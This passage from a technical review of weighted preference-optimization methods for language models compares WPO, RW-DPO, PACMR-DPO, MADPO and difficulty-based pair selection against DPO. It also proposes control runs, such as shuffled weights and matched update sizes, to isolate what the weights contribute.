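| CosyVoice, Qwen3-TTS speech | β = 0.1 for both | 3.27% and 2.60% | 3.22% and 3.29% | +0.05 and −0.69 |
| GPT-SoVITS, real speech | β = 0.1 for both | 18.12% and 5.25% | 13.03% and 4.58% | +5.09 and +0.67 |
| GPT-SoVITS, Qwen3-TTS speech | β = 0.1 for both | 7.54% and 4.46% | 7.59% and 4.77% | −0.05 and −0.31 |

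At β = 0.1, WPO beat DPO in three of the eight speech comparisons and lost in five. The researchers also tried two-stage training, in which the chosen response in the first stage combines the beginning of the expert's speech with a continuation by the model. With this training, WPO won four comparisons and lost four. The speech results come from single runs and have no measure of spread.

WPO's largest advantages over DPO appear where DPO makes the model worse. CosyVoice has an error rate of 3.87% on the first test set before any preference training, and at β = 0.01 both methods made it much worse, though WPO did somewhat less harm. With GPT-SoVITS and real speech, DPO nearly doubled the starting error rate of 9.50%, while WPO raised it by about a third. This pattern suggests that the weights can reduce the harm from bad updates, but it doesn't show that they improve training that already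 works.

None of these reruns tests WPO under the conditions it was designed for. Ackermann and colleagues used pairs generated by the fine-tuned model itself. In the speech experiments, the rejected responses also came from the fine-tuned model, which matters because most of WPO's benefit in Zhou and colleagues' ablation came from giving less weight to improbable rejected responses. A direct replication would use UltraFeedback pairs and the sampled alignment that Zhou and colleagues recommend. Yang and colleagues trained 12 baselines on UltraFeedback, but did not include WPO.

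### Controls that isolate the weights

Training with several random seeds shows how much of a gap is due to chance in the order of the data. In one of the label-noise experiments described below, a method's win rate had a standard deviation of 2.9 points across three seeds, which was larger than its gap to the closest competitor. Extra seeds do not reduce the error from using a limited number of prompts, so a test needs enough seeds and enough prompts.

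Unequal tuning can create a gap of similar size. Suppose all settings of a method work equally well and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best of three runs will score about 1.3 points above the average, and the best of 12 about 2.4 points above it. A weighted method with more parameters to tune gets more chances of a lucky run unless DPO gets the same number of runs. *LSC-DPO* avoided part of this problem by choosing the method's extra parameters on a separate part of the HH dataset before running AlpacaEval 2.

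Using the same β for both methods does not tune them equally. In the speech experiments, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 raised DPO's error rate by 25 points, whereas adding WPO's weights at β = 0.1 changed it by 0.2 points. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* reports that several DPO variants gave no consistent gain over SimPO and were often more sensitive to tuning. Copying baselines from other papers adds another source of error. With Llama 3 8B and pairs labelled by the reward model ArmoRM, SimPO has a length-controlled win rate of 53.7% in *FocalPO* (2025) and 51.7% in *AlphaPO*.

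An ordinary DPO run with matched update sizes tests whether the weights merely change how far the model moves. The experimenter records the size of the parameter update, after AdamW has rescaled the gradient, at every step of the weighted run and rescales the DPO run's updates to match. This control matters most for IS-DPO, whose weights shrink as training proceeds, but it is relevant to WPO too. In the speech experiments with Qwen3-TTS as the expert, WPO's final model had diverged from the starting model 12% less than DPO's on the expert's speech and 20% less on the starting model's own speech. Lowering DPO's learning rate slightly might reduce its divergence by as much.

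Shuffling the weights among the pairs in each batch is the most direct test of whether it matters which pair gets which weight. Shuffling doesn't change the total weight or the effective sample size, but a pair's weight no longer depends on its content. If shuffled weights work as well as the real ones, policy conformity is not the cause of the gain.

The version of MetaAPO with equal weights on old and new losses comes close to such a control. It lost 5.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 points on style-controlled Arena-Hard, and its MT-Bench score fell from 7.56 to 7.15. The total weight per prompt stayed the same, so the overall scale of the loss cannot explain the drop. But this version also generated responses for more prompts, so the two runs differed in data as well as weights.

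A weight can unintentionally favour long or short responses, so length needs a separate control. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, trained a model on the hardest 10% of UltraFeedback pairs. Its raw win rate was 2.7 points higher than that of a model trained on all the pairs, but with length control both models scored 18.4%. Shuffling weights only among pairs of similar length would show whether a gain comes from the weights' relation to length.

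The following runs separate the main explanations:

| Run to compare with the weighted model | Explanation it supports if it does equally well |
|---|---|
| DPO with the same seeds and tuning budget | The weights add nothing |
| DPO with each update rescaled to the weighted run's size | The gain comes from smaller steps or earlier stopping |
| Weights shuffled within each batch | Uneven weights help, whichever pairs get them |
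| Weights shuffled among pairs of similar length | The gain comes from favouring certain lengths |

Training these four runs and the weighted one with three seeds each takes 15 runs in total. If each run takes about one hour on eight H100 processors, as assumed earlier for an 8-billion-parameter model and 60,000 pairs, the computing time would cost about $360, not counting tuning and evaluation.

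Testing on tasks outside chat guards against a gain that reflects only the judge's taste. In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025), the DPO setting with the highest AlpacaEval 2 win rate scored 1.5% lower on a set of standard benchmarks than the paper's own method, MMPO. It helps to look at each task separately, because DPO's overall effect on such benchmarks is small and an average could easily hide the effect of the weights on a single task. In *When Data Is the Algorithm* (2025), Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues trained a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on UltraFeedback, and its average over 14 benchmarks rose by only 1.3 points. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 12.1% to 18.8%, while the score on IF-Eval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions, fell from 72.5% to 71.6%.

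### Weights for label reliability

Other methods give pairs weights that have nothing to do with whether the current policy would write the responses. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, estimate how far to trust each label. Their method, RW-DPO, gives the recorded label the probability

$$w\,\sigma(\Delta_\theta) + (1-w)\,\sigma(-\Delta_\theta).$$

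At $w = 1$ this is ordinary DPO. At $w = 0.5$ the pair has no effect on training, and at $w = 0$ it counts with its label reversed. After an initial DPO run, the method divides every margin by a robust measure of the margins' spread. A pair keeps its full weight unless its scaled margin is below a negative threshold (−0.85 in the language-model experiments), which means that the model clearly disagrees with the label.

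Luo and colleagues show that if half the labels were flipped, even someone who knew the true rewards would misjudge whether a label was flipped with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, where $d$ is the true reward gap. That is 27% for a gap of 1 and 5% for a gap of 3. Their theorems also guarantee that the method finds flipped labels with large reward gaps, but their language model settings do not meet the theorems' conditions.

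They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, flipping up to 30% of the labels at random. They then used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a DPO model trained on the original labels. The table gives the win rates, averaged over three seeds. PLC-DPO, another method from 2026, mixes each pair's loss with the loss for the reversed label.

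| Labels flipped | DPO | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 53.8% | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.7% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 54.0% | 55.1% |

Both methods protect against flipped labels, but the results do not show that finding those labels is what helps. The share of PLC-DPO's correction that fell on flipped pairs was 10%, 20% and 30% at the three flip rates, the same as if pairs had been chosen at random. For RW-DPO the share was between 26% and 51%, but it did no better. Both methods also beat DPO on the original labels. Limiting the influence of pairs whose labels contradict the model's ranking may therefore help for reasons other than label noise, such as preventing a few pairs that the model keeps ranking the other way from dominating the updates. Shuffling the weights would be a useful control here too.

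### Weights learned under noisy labels

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, train a small network to set the weights. The network takes the difference and the sum of the two responses' implicit rewards and returns two numbers, $a$ and $b$. The pair's weight is then

$$w = \sigma(a\,\Delta_\theta + b).$$

The method, PACMR-DPO, learns the weights without clean labels. It translates each prompt into Chinese and back into English, then adjusts the network so that the policy ranks the two responses in the same order for both versions.

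Llama 2 7B was trained with each method for one pass through the data, and GPT-5.1 compared PACMR-DPO's responses with DPO's on 800 prompts. Ties were common, so the last column gives the share of wins minus the share of losses.

| Task and share of flipped labels | Mean weight, correct labels | Mean weight, flipped labels | Win rate against DPO | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 20% | 0.72 | 0.33 | 61.6% | 48 points |
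| TL;DR, 30% | 0.69 | 0.39 | 61.1% | 53 points |
| TL;DR, 40% | 0.56 | 0.41 | 61.1% | 50 points |
| HH, 20% | 0.54 | 0.39 | 65.1% | 45 points |
| HH, 30% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 74.0% | 61 points |
| HH, 40% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 40.6% | 24 points |

In the last row the network barely distinguishes flipped labels from correct ones, but PACMR-DPO still wins far more often than it loses. Part of its advantage must come from something other than detecting wrong labels.

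An ablation suggests that the shape of the weight contributes to the gain. Qu and colleagues replaced the network with the fixed weight $\sigma(\Delta_\theta)$. On TL;DR with 30% of labels flipped, the fixed weight did as well as the learned weights (61.5% against 61.1%), and on HH with 40% flipped it still won by 20 points. DPO's gradient contains the factor $\sigma(-\Delta_\theta)$, so the fixed weight makes each update proportional to $\sigma(\Delta_\theta)\,\sigma(-\Delta_\theta)$. This product is largest for pairs the model cannot order and small for pairs it orders confidently, whether rightly or wrongly. The learned weights did much better in two other settings, winning 61.1% against 49.4% on TL;DR with 40% flipped and 74.0% against 63.9% on HH with 30% flipped.

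### Weights for reward margins

MADPO, which Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, introduced, weights a pair by how decisively a separate reward model prefers the chosen response. Let $h$ be the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's. The weight is

$$w = \frac{\sigma(c\,h)}{\sigma(h)},$$

where $c$ is above one for margins smaller than a threshold $\tau$ and below one for larger margins. If the reward model contradicts the label by at least $\tau$, the weight is simply one.

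For close pairs, the weights exaggerate the preference. With $h = 0.5$ and $c = 2$, a pair has a weight of 1.17 when the higher-reward response wins and 0.71 when it loses. DPO would learn to prefer the higher-reward response 62% of the time, and the weighted loss raises this to 73%. The policy fits a margin of $c\,h$ instead of $h$.

Rho is meant to have the opposite effect on easy pairs, but the exception for contradicted labels nearly cancels it. With $\tau = 7$, $h = 8$ and $c = 0.5$, the fitted margin should be 4, which would require a weight of about 54 on the rare labels that contradict the reward model. Capping that weight at one keeps training stable but leaves the fitted margin at 7.98. Rho's proposition that the policy fits $c\,h$ for every pair therefore fails beyond the threshold.

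Rho trained Qwen 2.5 7B on TL;DR and measured the share of wins minus the share of losses on 1,000 prompts. MADPO led DPO by 31 to 35 points, depending on the sampling temperature. It led β-DPO, which adjusts β for each batch, by 2 to 11 points, though the low end is within the sampling error of at most 3.2 points. DPO led the starting model by 42 to 45 points. A version of MADPO that only damps easy pairs led the starting model by 48 to 52 points, and a version that only amplifies close pairs led it by 80 to 83. Amplifying close pairs therefore accounts for nearly all of the gain.

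A smaller β might produce much of the same gain. Doubling the margin that the policy must fit has the same effect on its log-ratios as halving β. With $c = 4$, which Rho uses in one test, MADPO gives the closest pairs an effective β that is a quarter of the nominal value. Rho tried no β below 0.01 for DPO. Running DPO at β = 0.0025 would show whether it matters that only close pairs get the smaller β.

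### Selecting pairs by difficulty

Qi and colleagues select pairs instead of weighting them. They compute each pair's implicit reward gap with a model that has already been through DPO, keep the 10% with the smallest gaps and train another model on those. Fine-tuned Tulu 3 8B models trained on four datasets had the following length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Dataset | Hardest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
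|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

Training on the hardest pairs beats training on random pairs every time, but by only 0.9 to 1.3 points, and each gap has a standard error of up to 1.9 points. Training on random pairs comes within 1.3 points of training on the full dataset, and beats it on Skywork. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that DPO needs few pairs than that hard pairs work better than random ones.

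Qi and colleagues' rule ranks gaps by numerical value, so a gap of −5 comes before a gap of 0. The first pairs it selects are therefore those where the scoring model scores the rejected response furthest above the chosen one, not the borderline cases Qi and colleagues describe. Djuhera and colleagues found that a reward model agreed with only 70% to 80% of the labels in four open DPO datasets, including UltraFeedback. If the scoring model also disagreed with 20% to 30% of the labels, the "hardest" 10% would consist entirely of pairs where it scores the rejected response higher.

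*FocalPO* takes the opposite approach and gives more weight to pairs that the model already orders correctly.

### Pairs that the rules rank oppositely

The next table applies four of these rules to the same pairs. For simplicity, the reward model and the policy give each pair the same margin, which is positive when their ranking matches the label. The RW-DPO column gives the weight after one update with the threshold at −0.85. The MADPO column uses $\tau = 2$ and lets $c$ range from 0.5 to 4.

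| Margin | RW-DPO | Fixed weight $\sigma(\Delta_\theta)$ | MADPO | Order of selection by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (clear agreement) | 1 | 0.98 | 0.93 | Fourth |
| 0.5 (slight agreement) | 1 | 0.62 | 1.17 | Third |
| −0.5 (slight disagreement) | 1 | 0.38 | 0.71 | Second |
| −4 (clear disagreement) | 0.58 | 0.02 | 1 | First |

The rules differ most on the last pair. Difficulty-based selection picks it first and MADPO leaves it at full weight, while the other two nearly remove it. In RW-DPO, a weight of 0.58 leaves at most a sixth of the pair's usual effect, because a weight of 0.5 means no effect. Policy conformity is not in the table because it doesn't depend on the margin. If the current policy gives both responses high probability but clearly contradicts the label, WPO gives the pair a high weight and RW-DPO gives it a low one. The high weight is better if the label corrects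 a mistake the policy often makes, and the low weight is better if the label is wrong.

A reward model and a policy can also disagree about which response is better. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair in which the reward model's margin was 6.2 in favour of the chosen response and the policy's was 5.5 in favour of the rejected one, which was the correct answer. Subtracting the policy's margin of −5.5 from the reward model's gives 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, so a rule that selects pairs with the most room for improvement would rank this one near the top. The paper's own rule ignores direction and subtracts the size of the policy's margin from the size of the reward model's, which gives 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. GPT-4 agreed with the labels more often for pairs selected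 by this rule than for those selected by the signed difference, which suggests that many pairs on which the reward model and policy strongly disagree are mislabelled.

In their experiments, training on the top 40% of pairs by this score beat training on a random 40% by 2.5 points for Llama 3 8B and 6.2 points for Gemma 2 9B on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. Yang and colleagues used the same score to choose which pairs to supplement with new responses. This method did worse than generating new pairs for every prompt, by 1.0 point with Llama 3.1 8B and 6.7 points with Qwen 2.5 7B.

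Relabelling a small sample would show which kind of rule suits a dataset. A team could draw 200 pairs where the current model clearly ranks the rejected response above the chosen one, and ask people to judge them without seeing the original labels. If most of the labels are wrong, the pairs should count for less. If most are right, the pairs show the model's most important mistakes to correct in training, and a reliability weight would reduce their influence.
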